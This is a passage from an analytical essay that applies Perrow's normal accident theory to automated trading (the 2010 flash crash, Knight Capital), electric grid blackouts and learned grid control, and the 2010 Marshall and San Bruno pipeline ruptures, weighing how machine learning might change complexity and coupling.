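The seller could have set a minimum price or a slower pace, as it had done before. This is the best argument, under Perrow's test of ordinary care, for calling the crash a component failure accident, and more care would probably have made the crash milder. But other investors trading on their view of the economy sold over 45,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, more than the program's 35,000. The seller also could not have known that its order would set off pauses at firms in a different market, or that those pauses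 would expose investors to stub quotes.

Traders could not see what was happening either, because the offers near the current E-Mini price misled them much as the valve light misled operators at Three Mile Island. According to Berman, those offers stayed stable through most of the afternoon and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow, while offers further from the current price were disappearing. Total offers fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later.

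Berman illustrates the resulting confusion with Procter & Gamble, a household goods company. When its shares were down 23 percent, buyers across the whole market were offering less than $25 million for them. The shares fell further, until they were down 36 percent, then rose by more than 25 percent in the next five minutes. Even the SEC took three months to collect the order data for shares into one database.

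The flash crash is therefore close to a system accident. It differs from Perrow's usual pattern because hardly anything broke. The sell program, the arbitrage and the firms' pauses all worked as intended, and the harm came from how they affected one another.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker in New Jersey that handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, an incomplete software update caused 45 minutes of unintended trading that lost the firm over $460 million. Knight accepted the SEC's order on the incident, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), without admitting or denying its findings.

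Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones to send to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the move.

In 2012 Knight Capital wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at retail investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete at the same time. Knight began installing the new code in stages on July 27, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

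When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders to the exchanges. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

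Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it fell behind when volume was high.

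The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. By Perrow's test, this makes Knight's loss a component failure accident, though it had some features typical of complex systems. The reused flag was a common-mode connection between old and new functions, and Power Peg was the kind of interaction Perrow described as planned and then forgotten.

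The case is stronger evidence of tight coupling. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, and Knight's staff could not diagnose the fault before large losses built up. An interlock could have cut off the router when the account passed its limit. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to have such controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses had brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

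The damage outside Knight was limited. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's orders made up over half the trading. Some investors overpaid and others gained, but the SEC's order describes no wider crash. Knight's router was tightly coupled internally, but the market around it was able to absorb the disruption that morning.

### When one firm's buffer disturbs the others

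*Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies Perrow's theory to the whole market. From 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at one trading firm, Min and Borch concluded that automated markets have complex interactions and tight coupling, which make them prone to large accidents. They recommend that trading firms adopt the practices of high reliability organizations, but add that under some market conditions, one firm's careful practices can make the market as a whole less stable.

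A firm that stops trading when prices look wrong sensibly protects itself, but if many firms do so at different moments, as happened in 2010, the remaining traders have nobody to trade with. Berman compared them to a stadium crowd in which half the people stand and half sit, so not everyone can see. The five-second pause in the E-Mini applied to everyone at once, and prices steadied after it. One firm's pause can therefore be a buffer for that firm and a disturbance for everyone else, so judges can disagree about coupling if one is considering the firm and the other the market.

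Interviews can show how traders understand these risks, but not how often a firm's caution has made a market worse. The 2010 data support Min and Borch's argument, but only for one afternoon. Many firms would benefit from the ordinary practices first, as Knight's case illustrates. Ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened. It corrected that system without checking whether its other systems lacked similar controls.

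Regulators responded to the flash crash by adding shared buffers. Exchanges began a trial in which trading in a stock would pause if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The trial started with the companies in the S&P 500 and was later extended to about a thousand companies and a number of funds. Trading paused in about a dozen stocks over the first few months. In November 2010 the SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes. Berman supported stricter price limits but conceded that they treat the symptom and may leave the causes of erratic prices in place.

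### What machine learning changes

A learned model can advise a fund manager by forecasting prices, or it can act by choosing the size and timing of orders. It learns its rules from past market data, which could help or harm in conditions like those of 2010. A model that had learned to slow down when buy orders disappear might have spread the 2010 sale over the whole afternoon. But a model trained mostly on calm days could learn that high volume means plenty of buyers, because on those days it often does. The CFTC and SEC staffs called this assumption unreliable in volatile markets. Programmers had built a similar assumption into the sell program by hand, but it would be harder to find in a learned model because it isn't written in any line of code.

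A trading model that keeps updating itself could also drift while prices are calm, as adaptive controllers do in quiet periods. This is an argument by analogy, and neither the flash crash nor Knight's loss is evidence for it.

Regulators have worried more about models that behave alike. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading more correlated. Two firms that train similar models on the same price history could sell at the same moment without ever exchanging information. This would have the effect of a common-mode connection without shared equipment. If both firms relied on the same general-purpose model, they would have a direct common-mode connection.

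The warning is a forecast, and the flash crash supports only part of it. Firms with separate programs did pull back together in 2010, and this hurt the market. But they pulled back because they had hit similar risk limits and distrusted the same prices, so traders can behave alike without machine learning. It is less clear that machine learning makes this more common. Trading firms profit from spotting what their rivals miss, so they have reason to use different data and keep their methods secret. But training favors whatever worked in the past, and successful patterns in public prices are available to every firm.

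A fair test would compare how firms with learned strategies and firms with hand-written ones trade during the same shock. Correlated trading on a calm day would be weak evidence, since firms may be reacting to the same news. Regulators would also need better records than they had in 2010, when Berman's team could not reconstruct trading to the millisecond. Until such a comparison exists, it is reasonable to treat similar behavior as a plausible danger and to keep safeguards that work even if the models behave alike. *From latent risk to market collapse*, a paper that applies Perrow's theory to flash crashes, likewise recommends several layers of diverse defenses.

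Human review helps mainly with slow decisions. A fund manager has time to question a model's advice to sell $4 billion of futures, and before the flash crash of 2010 could have asked why the order had no price limit. Nobody can approve each trade a high-frequency program makes. Firms that switched to manual trading during the crash could cover only part of the market, so people provide less of a buffer when trading volume surges.

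### Financial losses and Perrow's threshold

A market can be as complex and tightly coupled as a nuclear plant without being able to kill as many people. Neither the flash crash nor Knight's loss came near Perrow's threshold of hundreds of deaths. Money is easier to restore than lives, since exchanges can cancel trades and a firm can raise new capital. These remedies only partly make up for the losses, and some investors' trades in the 2010 crash were not cancelled.

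Financial crises can ruin far more people than a chemical leak can, and after the 2008 crisis several scholars used Perrow's theory to explain how. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) argues that the financial sector had become highly complex and tightly coupled, which let a component failure, unusually high mortgage defaults, grow into a system accident. *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, also calls the crisis a systems accident, but one in which few existing parts had failed and the by-products of financial innovations interacted.

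Perrow rejected this use of his theory. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he argued that financial elites had changed the rules to serve themselves, knowing that this could harm their firms, their clients and the public. He also argued that complexity and coupling made the deception easier. He described his evidence, which included a decade of deregulation, as anecdotal.

*The Global Crisis of 2007–2009* (2010) takes a position between the two, calling the breakdown a "normal accident" but saying that a series of political, regulatory and organizational decisions created the conditions for it. This account fits the history better than bad luck alone. By his own strict test, however, Perrow was right to reject the label, because people had ignored plentiful warnings. His argument holds even if some bankers did not understand the danger.

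The 2008 crisis is also weak evidence about trading programs, because it grew out of mortgage lending over several years. In 2010 the market recovered most of its sudden loss within about 20 minutes. A future crash could in principle bankrupt several large firms before regulators could cancel trades, and those failures could then spread to banks and employers. This is the most plausible way automated trading could do lasting harm to people who own no shares. Neither the 2010 crash nor the Knight accident got that far, though Knight itself came close to bankruptcy.

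Even then, most of the harm to health and life would come slowly, through lost jobs and savings. Perrow's threshold excludes such harm, as it does ordinary pollution. Readers may reasonably think the threshold too narrow for finance, but widening it here would mean widening it for every other system on the chart.

### Placement

The system here includes the US markets for shares and stock-index futures, with their exchanges, trading firms, programs, staff and shared rules for pausing trading. It also includes shared equipment, because a data-center cooling failure halted futures trading in 2025. It excludes banks and mortgage lenders. "Without machine learning" means trading by programs that follow written rules, as in 2010 and 2012.

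| | Interactions | Coupling | Catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without machine learning** | Complex: feedback between programs and hidden links between markets | Tight: prices can collapse in minutes, with shared pauses as the main buffer | Below Perrow's threshold |
| **Machine learning advising** | Complex | Looser for investment decisions that wait for a person, but still tight once orders reach the market | Below Perrow's threshold |
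| **Machine learning acting** | Complex, and possibly more so if models learn similar strategies | Tight: no person can review each trade | Below Perrow's threshold, with a possible but unproven route to a wider financial crisis |

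## Machine-learning control of electric grids

The operators of an electric grid have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. They cannot pause it the way an exchange can stop trading for five seconds while prices settle, which puts grids in the tightly coupled half of Perrow's chart. Their position on the complexity axis is less obvious. The best evidence comes from two large blackouts, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, although machine learning caused neither.

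### Why a grid is tightly coupled, and what loosens it

The cost of storing electricity is one reason for this tight coupling, although batteries have weakened it since 2004. Another, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), is that operators cannot steer alternating current down a chosen route as they could steer water with valves. The current divides among all the available paths, so when one line fails, the others pick up its share immediately.

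Any mismatch between supply and demand affects the whole network. All the generators run in step, at 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. This frequency rises when there is too much generation and falls when there is too little, so instruments in Albany can detect the failure of a power station in Atlanta. Large swings in frequency can damage turbine blades, so automatic devices disconnect generators to protect them.

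Operators have several buffers against this. They keep generating capacity in reserve, and they run the grid so that it would stay stable after losing any single important line or generator, a rule known as the N-1 criterion. When demand is low, one power station can easily substitute for another. If the frequency still falls too far, automatic load shedding cuts off blocks of customers to save the rest. The network can also split into "islands", each of which survives if its supply and demand roughly match. Engineers have to build all of these buffers in beforehand.

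### The blackout of August 14, 2003

The 2003 blackout hit an area of eight US states and Ontario with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The trouble began in northern Ohio, at the utility FirstEnergy. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in its control room stopped working, and the operators got no warning that it had. From 3:05 the company began to lose high-voltage lines. Power lines stretch and sag as the current heats them. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall under its lines, and three lines sagged into branches and disconnected. People outside the company telephoned about odd readings, but the operators had no alarms to confirm that anything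 was wrong.

Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The lower-voltage network in northern Ohio began to collapse at 3:39, and at 4:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected. The failure then spread through Ohio and Michigan. By 4:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern network, and by 4:12 it had broken into several islands.

The same grid was loosely coupled for most of the afternoon and tightly coupled at the end. Nearly two hours passed between the alarm failure and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. That was long enough for operators to cut off some customers around Cleveland and protect everyone else, but they did not know they needed to. After the line was lost, the cascade took about six minutes, too fast for any control room to diagnose.

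The silent alarm misled operators much as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. But the blackout does not meet Perrow's strict test for a system accident. The task force told the two governments that the blackout could have been prevented. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarized the causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power, the part of an electric current that controls voltage. Trimming trees is ordinary care. FirstEnergy and others had also violated voluntary reliability standards, and the most important of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make those standards mandatory. The blackout was a component failure accident that spread widely because the grid is tightly coupled.

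### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, affecting more than 50 million people. Digital Substation, a trade site, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

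Reactive power does no useful work, but producing it raises the voltage nearby and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Large conventional generators can adjust their reactive power continuously as the voltage changes. Wind and solar plants can do this too, but Spanish rules required them to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and useful power, regardless of the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that wind and sun supplied about 70 percent of Spain's generation on the day of the blackout. Voltage has to be controlled locally, but only ten conventional plants were helping to control it, and few of them were in the south.

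Between 12:03 and 12:08, power on the Iberian grid began to swing back and forth, which Bialek attributes to a faulty controller at a single solar plant. A second swing, involving much of Europe, followed from 12:19 to 12:22. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure, which included reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. These steps damped the swings, but they also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, reports that the voltage was still within the permitted range afterwards.

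The collapse took less than 90 seconds. The times and amounts below come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 onward | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
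| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, stops |

The renewable plants had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates how much absorption was lost in the first reduction. At a typical fixed setting, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for every unit of useful power, so cutting output by 500 MW removed about 100 MVAr (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and their protective devices then disconnected them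 as well.

Those devices were interlocks, each meant to protect its own plant from high voltage, but together they spread the failure, much as trading firms' separate pauses did in the flash crash. Load shedding also activated as designed when the frequency fell, but cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines, which Bialek notes raised the voltage further. Engineers had designed load shedding for power shortages, and it could not stop a cascade driven by voltage.

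Operators also could not directly see what was happening. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the transmission line beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. The relevant voltage was on the plant's side of the transformer, where the grid operator was not measuring it. Operators also could not monitor thousands of rooftop solar systems, some of which were disconnecting too. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as acknowledging that it could not determine why some generators had tripped, because their owners had no recordings of the fault.

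### Whether the Iberian blackout was a system accident

The panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E's president called the blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (quoted in Euronews, 2026), and none of them would have caused the collapse alone. The operators' attempts to fix one problem made another worse. This is the strongest argument for calling the blackout a system accident, and it is much stronger than the argument for the 2003 blackout.

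There were plenty of warnings, however. Several conventional generators gave the required voltage support less than 75 percent of the time and faced no penalty. Some plants had set their protective devices to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the usual European limit was 420. Its plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The panel also found very similar causes in a 2024 incident in southeast Europe. Bialek reports that Spain's regulator opened an investigation in April 2026 into alleged violations by the grid operator and power companies.

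Albustami and Taha write that the exact path of the collapse would have been hard to predict, but the elements of its mechanism were visible beforehand. The mechanism matters more for Perrow's test of ordinary care. The panel's simulations showed that more spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade, and enforcing the existing rules would have supplied some of that capacity. The blackout therefore probably fails the test. This is less certain than for the 2003 blackout, because the renewable plants that contributed to the cascade by holding their ratio fixed were doing what Spanish rules required.

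Comparing the 2003 and 2025 blackouts helps place grids on Perrow's interaction axis. In 2003 one overloaded line led to the next, and a well-informed operator could have followed the sequence. In 2025 operators faced hidden links between power swings, voltage, plant settings and rooftop panels. Bialek thinks such surprises will become more common because software-run electronic converters are replacing heavy spinning machines whose behavior engineers understand well. This evidence suggests that grids were moving toward complex interactions before anyone gave machine learning control of them.

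### How a learned grid controller works

The best-known tests of learned grid control are the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Contestants write programs that operate a simulated grid in five-minute steps over simulated days or weeks.

At each step the program receives the observed state of the grid: the output of each generator, the demand at each point, how close each line is to its limit, and which equipment is connected to what. It can then do nothing, connect or disconnect a line, change the output of generators, or rearrange the connections inside a substation, where several lines meet. Rearranging connections costs almost nothing and can divert power away from an overloaded line, but even a modest grid has tens of thousands of possible arrangements, too many for people to compare in a few minutes.

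The simulator calculates the resulting power flows. If a line stays overloaded for several steps, it disconnects and its power moves to other lines, and a cascade may follow. The program receives a reward for keeping the grid running cheaply, and a blackout ends the run. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program goes through many such runs and gradually becomes more likely to choose the actions that led to higher rewards.

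In one of the 2020 contests, a simulated opponent also disconnected power lines at awkward moments. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won. The best entries prevented blackouts in many, but not all, of the test scenarios where doing nothing would have led to one. Most of the successful entries relied only partly on machine learning. They typically left the grid alone until a line neared its limit, then used the trained model to shortlist actions, and tested these in the simulator before choosing one. A later edition also required programs to warn a human operator when they predicted trouble, and limited how often they could do so.

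These results are of little use for judging how a program would handle a crisis like the one in Spain. The simulator calculates steady flows every five minutes, and the Iberian grid collapsed in less than a third of that time. A program trained to relieve overloaded lines would also get no training on voltages that rise because lines are too lightly loaded. It could learn that reconnecting lines is nearly always safe, since in the simulator it usually is. Conventional studies have similar gaps. Albustami and Taha point out that most research on cascades follows overloaded lines, and that routine security checks ignore the voltage at which each plant's protection will disconnect it.

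### What operators let machine learning do

Grid operators mainly use machine learning to forecast. Britain's system operator, for example, uses solar forecasts from a model built by the nonprofit Open Climate Fix, which help its staff decide how much reserve to hold. In 2025 PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, announced a project with Google to speed up its review of applications to connect new power plants. Neither system sends commands to the grid.

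Tools that advise on switching are at an earlier stage. RTE and the Dutch operator TenneT are partners in AI4REALNET, a European research project on tools that propose actions to control-room staff. Learned controllers that act directly on transmission networks still appear to be limited to simulators and trials.

Grids do rely heavily on simpler automatic controls. Generators adjust their own output and voltage, and protective devices disconnect equipment in a fraction of a second, all by fixed rules that engineers can inspect. Spain had less of this automation than it needed in 2025. Operators had to switch its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during the swings. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, only about 58 percent of the reactors'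 capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The panel recommended automating the reactors and having renewable plants respond to voltage wherever possible. Neither change requires machine learning, which suggests that operators who want faster responses will turn first to devices with fixed rules, at least for problems they already understand.

### Does learned control add complexity or restore slack?

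A good machine-learning program could loosen a grid's coupling by shortening the time needed to notice, diagnose and correct a problem. The physics would stay the same, since supply must still match demand and a lost line will shift its load just as quickly. This supports part of the view that learned control leaves a grid's coupling as it was and makes its interactions more complex.

The 2003 blackout is the best example in favor of machine-learning control. The operators had almost two hours, and a program that recognized the pattern of line losses and recommended cutting off some customers could have saved the rest of the network. But it would have needed its own source of data. If it had run on the same computers as the alarms, it might have failed with them, and operators who were used to its advice would have been even more confident that all was well.

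In Spain, advice from a program would have been useful in the half hour before the collapse. The program could have warned operators that reconnecting lines would use up the remaining voltage margin, and suggested which shunt reactors to keep connected. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow by the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that responds automatically could have limited the voltage.

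Albustami and Taha show how much a fast program might achieve, though theirs uses a physical model of the grid instead of a trained one. It checks whether a possible event, such as losing a plant, would push any other plant past the voltage at which it disconnects, then looks for the cheapest correction. They tried it on 185 events in four standard test grids. In simulation, 55 of the events caused further disconnections. The method flagged all 55, along with five harmless ones. Checking every event for one grid took between 0.4 and 71 seconds.

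Corrections were harder to find than warnings. On the three grids where events pushed plants past the limit, the method found a sufficient correction for 34 of 60 such events. In most of the other cases, the voltage jumped past the limit instantly, so a faster response would not help and an operator has to keep the grid out of that state in the first place. Redesigning the plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage worked better. In the worst event on each of the three grids, it reduced the number of plants that disconnected from 11, 4 and 17 to 2, 0 and 1.

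The method also needed good measurements. With only transmission-side readings, which were often all the Spanish operator had, it could not reach a safety conclusion for 98 percent of the plants. A learned controller would lack the same information but would probably still produce an answer, and operators might not be able to tell from the answer that it was a guess. This is a serious argument against letting such a controller act on a grid with many unmeasured parts.

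The evidence is weaker for the second half of the claim, that learning makes interactions more complex. A learned controller would create a new feedback loop, since its actions change the readings it then responds to. If it ran many substations, it would also be a common-mode connection between them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a future grid with many AI programs, where trading programs might herd together or different programs might produce chaotic markets. These scenarios are not based on observed failures. The closest real evidence is the Spanish solar plant whose faulty controller, which was ordinary software as far as anyone has reported, set off a swing across the peninsula. The case shows that one faulty controller can disturb a large grid, and a learned one would be harder to inspect beforehand.

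Advice from machine learning could loosen a grid's coupling in the minutes or hours before a cascade, provided that operators can check it against independent measurements. The case for letting machine learning act directly on the grid is weaker, because when a response is needed within seconds and only a machine is fast enough, fixed automatic devices can do much of the same work, and engineers can predict what those devices will do.

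### Deaths in a long blackout

Long blackouts can kill people. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. In February 2021, during a severe winter storm, the Texas grid operator ordered power cuts that left millions of homes without electricity, some for days. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold. Some of those people would have died even if the power had stayed on, but deaths from a long blackout in extreme weather can reach the hundreds.

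How long a blackout lasts depends largely on how quickly operators can restart the grid, which is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. After the 2025 blackout, restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in Spain. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local plants failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighboring areas. Some generators and local network companies also lost their telephone links. In mild spring weather, the delay mostly disrupted trains, traffic lights and phones, but it would have been far more dangerous in extreme heat or cold.

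A blackout also disrupts many other systems at once. Hospitals and water pumps switch to backup power, driverless taxis can stop in traffic, and nuclear reactors need backup generators to cool their cores after shutdown. These generators worked during the 2003 blackout. If they failed at even one plant, a blackout could lead to the kind of contamination that Perrow feared most, although that would also be a nuclear plant accident.

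Most blackout deaths happen in separate homes over several days, so grids fall just short of Perrow's threshold if we read it literally. But deaths from cold on the second night of a blackout result much more directly from the accident than deaths years after a financial crisis result from the crisis. It is therefore reasonable to treat grids as a borderline case.

### Placement

The system here is a large interconnected transmission grid, with its power plants, protective devices, control rooms and operating rules. It includes small solar systems, because their disconnection can affect the whole grid. It excludes the internal workings of nuclear plants and other customers.

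| | Interactions | Coupling | Catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without machine learning** | Moderately complex, and becoming more so as software-run converters replace spinning machines | Tight: a cascade can take seconds or minutes, though there may be hours of warning | Borderline: a long blackout in extreme weather can kill hundreds, but over days |
| **Machine learning advising** | Moderately complex | Looser before a cascade if operators can check the advice, unchanged once one begins | Borderline |
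| **Machine learning acting** | Probably more complex: new feedback, and shared errors if one controller runs many substations | Tight: faster correction of slow problems, but little time for a person to stop a wrong action | Borderline, with a greater risk if the controller also hinders the restart |

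## Machine-learning control of oil and gas pipelines

An electric grid can collapse in seconds, but pipeline operators usually have minutes or hours to respond, and they can stop the pipeline if they are unsure. Two American pipelines, an oil line in a wetland and a gas line under a suburb, ruptured within seven weeks of each other in 2010. Neither accident involved machine learning, but together they show how useful that extra time is.

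### How a control room runs a pipeline

An oil pipeline has a series of pump stations, with valves that can close off the sections between them. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the Canadian company Enbridge ran one. Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Indiana to Ontario. Operators in Edmonton, Alberta, monitored pressures and flows along the line on screens and sent commands to start pumps or move valves.

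Separate software calculated how much oil each section should contain, compared this with the meter readings, and raised an alarm if too much oil was missing. A 5-minute alarm indicated a large leak, and 20-minute and 2-hour alarms smaller ones. An analyst then advised the operators whether to treat the alarm as valid.

Gas lines use compressors instead of pumps. Misra, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal compression in natural gas networks*, noted that many operators set their compressors by intuition and experience. Gas can be compressed, so the line also stores it. This stored gas, called linepack, is a buffer in Perrow's sense. *Multi-Stage Linear Decision Rules for Stochastic Control of Natural Gas Networks* (2021) calculates that linepack can absorb uncertain demand without large changes in supply. But the buffer is limited. In simulations by Hyett and Pagnier (2023), in *Control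 of Line Pack in Natural Gas System*, linepack and pressure drifted when operators controlled the flow but could not be sure of demand. Oil hardly compresses, so an oil line stores much less this way, but its operators can switch off the pumps and let the oil stand.

Pipelines have mostly linear interactions. The stations are miles apart, each does the same job for the next, and a disturbance travels along the pipe in an order that operators know. One exception is that gas-fired power plants pass fluctuations in wind and solar power on to the gas network. Another is that operators never see the pipe itself and have to infer its condition from pressure readings. Perrow lists this kind of indirect information as a feature of complex systems.

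### Marshall, Michigan

Line 6B split open near Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, as an operator was shutting it down for a planned ten-hour stop. Three alarms appeared almost at once, and a 5-minute leak alarm came on by 6:03. The analyst on duty blamed column separation, a pocket of vapor where oil does not completely fill the line. The leak alarm cleared when the oil stopped moving, as it always did, and this reassured the staff.

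Column separation is usually harmless, and operators can close the gap by pumping in more oil. But a rupture also leaves a gap, so the software showed the same thing in both cases. The analysts also knew that the software was unreliable during column separation, so once they had settled on that diagnosis, they had a reason to dismiss every further leak alarm.

Enbridge restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. and pumped for about an hour. Oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal in Ontario had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told the terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking." After a second restart, from 7:20 to 7:52, he said it looked like a leak. A supervisor had just approved a third restart when a worker from a local gas utility called at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek. Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the break a minute later.

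The NTSB estimated the spill at 843,444 gallons and calculated that 81 percent of it had entered the line during the two restarts. The spill may have been larger, since the Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that crews had recovered 1.2 million gallons. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by mid-2012.

Some of the confusion came from a complex interaction between the leak software and an inspection meant to prevent ruptures. A device that searches for cracks was traveling through the line that day, and staff had closed the valves at one pump station to accommodate it. The closure cut the software off from live pressure readings there and produced extra signs of column separation, which made the rupture alarms less believable.

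By Perrow's strict definition, Marshall was still a component failure accident rather than a system accident, because ordinary care could have prevented both the rupture and most of the spill. A 2005 inspection had found six crack-like defects in the section that later broke, one of them 51.6 inches long, and Enbridge left them unrepaired. The NTSB repeated the company's calculations and found that correcting any one of several errors, such as ignoring the inspection tool's margin of error, would have put the longest defect on the list for excavation. Enbridge also required operators to stop a line if they could not explain a problem within ten minutes. It had adopted this rule after a 1991 spill of 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota, where its staff had also blamed column separation and kept pumping, but by 2010 operators were used to exceeding the limit.

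### San Bruno, California

On September 9, 2010, Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) employees were working on the power supply at the company's Milpitas Terminal. According to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), a short circuit at 5:21 p.m. cut power to the devices that measured pipeline pressure, and the valves that regulate pressure then opened fully. The CPUC reports that a backup valve that needed no electronic signal held the pressure near 386 pounds per square inch (psi). The National Transportation Safety Board's *Preliminary Report* (2010) gives 375 psi as the specified operating limit of the pipeline, Line 132, and 400 psi as the maximum that PG&E considered allowable.

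The backup valve, an interlock, worked, but its setting was based on the assumption that the pipe was sound. At 6:11 p.m., 39 miles from the terminal, the line broke at a partly welded seam in a section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The gas ignited almost immediately, and the linepack, which steadies a gas line in normal operation, fueled the fire. The NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) records eight deaths, 38 homes destroyed and 70 damaged, and an estimated release of 47.6 million cubic feet of gas. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, reports that 51 people needed hospital care.

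PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow. Its control room had no real-time leak-detection model, and its staff did not at first notice the pressure falling at a station beyond the break. Two mechanics who had reported for work without waiting for orders eventually closed the nearest valves by hand. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PHMSA concludes that automatic or remotely controlled valves would have cut this delay considerably. PG&E had argued in a 2006 memorandum that such valves would do little for safety because most damage occurs in the first 30 seconds. That may be true of the explosion, but the fire at San Bruno continued to spread to other houses and kept firefighters out of the area.

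San Bruno was also a component failure accident, because the pipe was defective and PG&E had not found out. The NTSB's chair made this point in a quote in the Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion*, saying, "It was not a question of if the pipe would fail, but when." The accident looks something like a system accident, because an electrical fault reached several sensors at once and a hidden weld then failed 39 miles away, but the sequence is easy to follow, since higher pressure will break a pipe at its weakest point. The flaw would have been visible when the pipe was installed, and a pressure test would probably have revealed it later. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PG&E also finds that a proper plan for the electrical work could have avoided or limited the rise in pressure.

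### Comparing the clocks

| | Marshall | San Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| **Detectable flaw to rupture** | 5 years after the 2005 inspection | 54 years after installation |
| **First alarm to rupture** | None: the alarms began with the rupture | 49 minutes |
| **Rupture to recognition** | More than 17 hours | 7 minutes for one operator, over 40 for some colleagues |
| **Rupture to closed valves** | 17 hours 20 minutes | 95 minutes |

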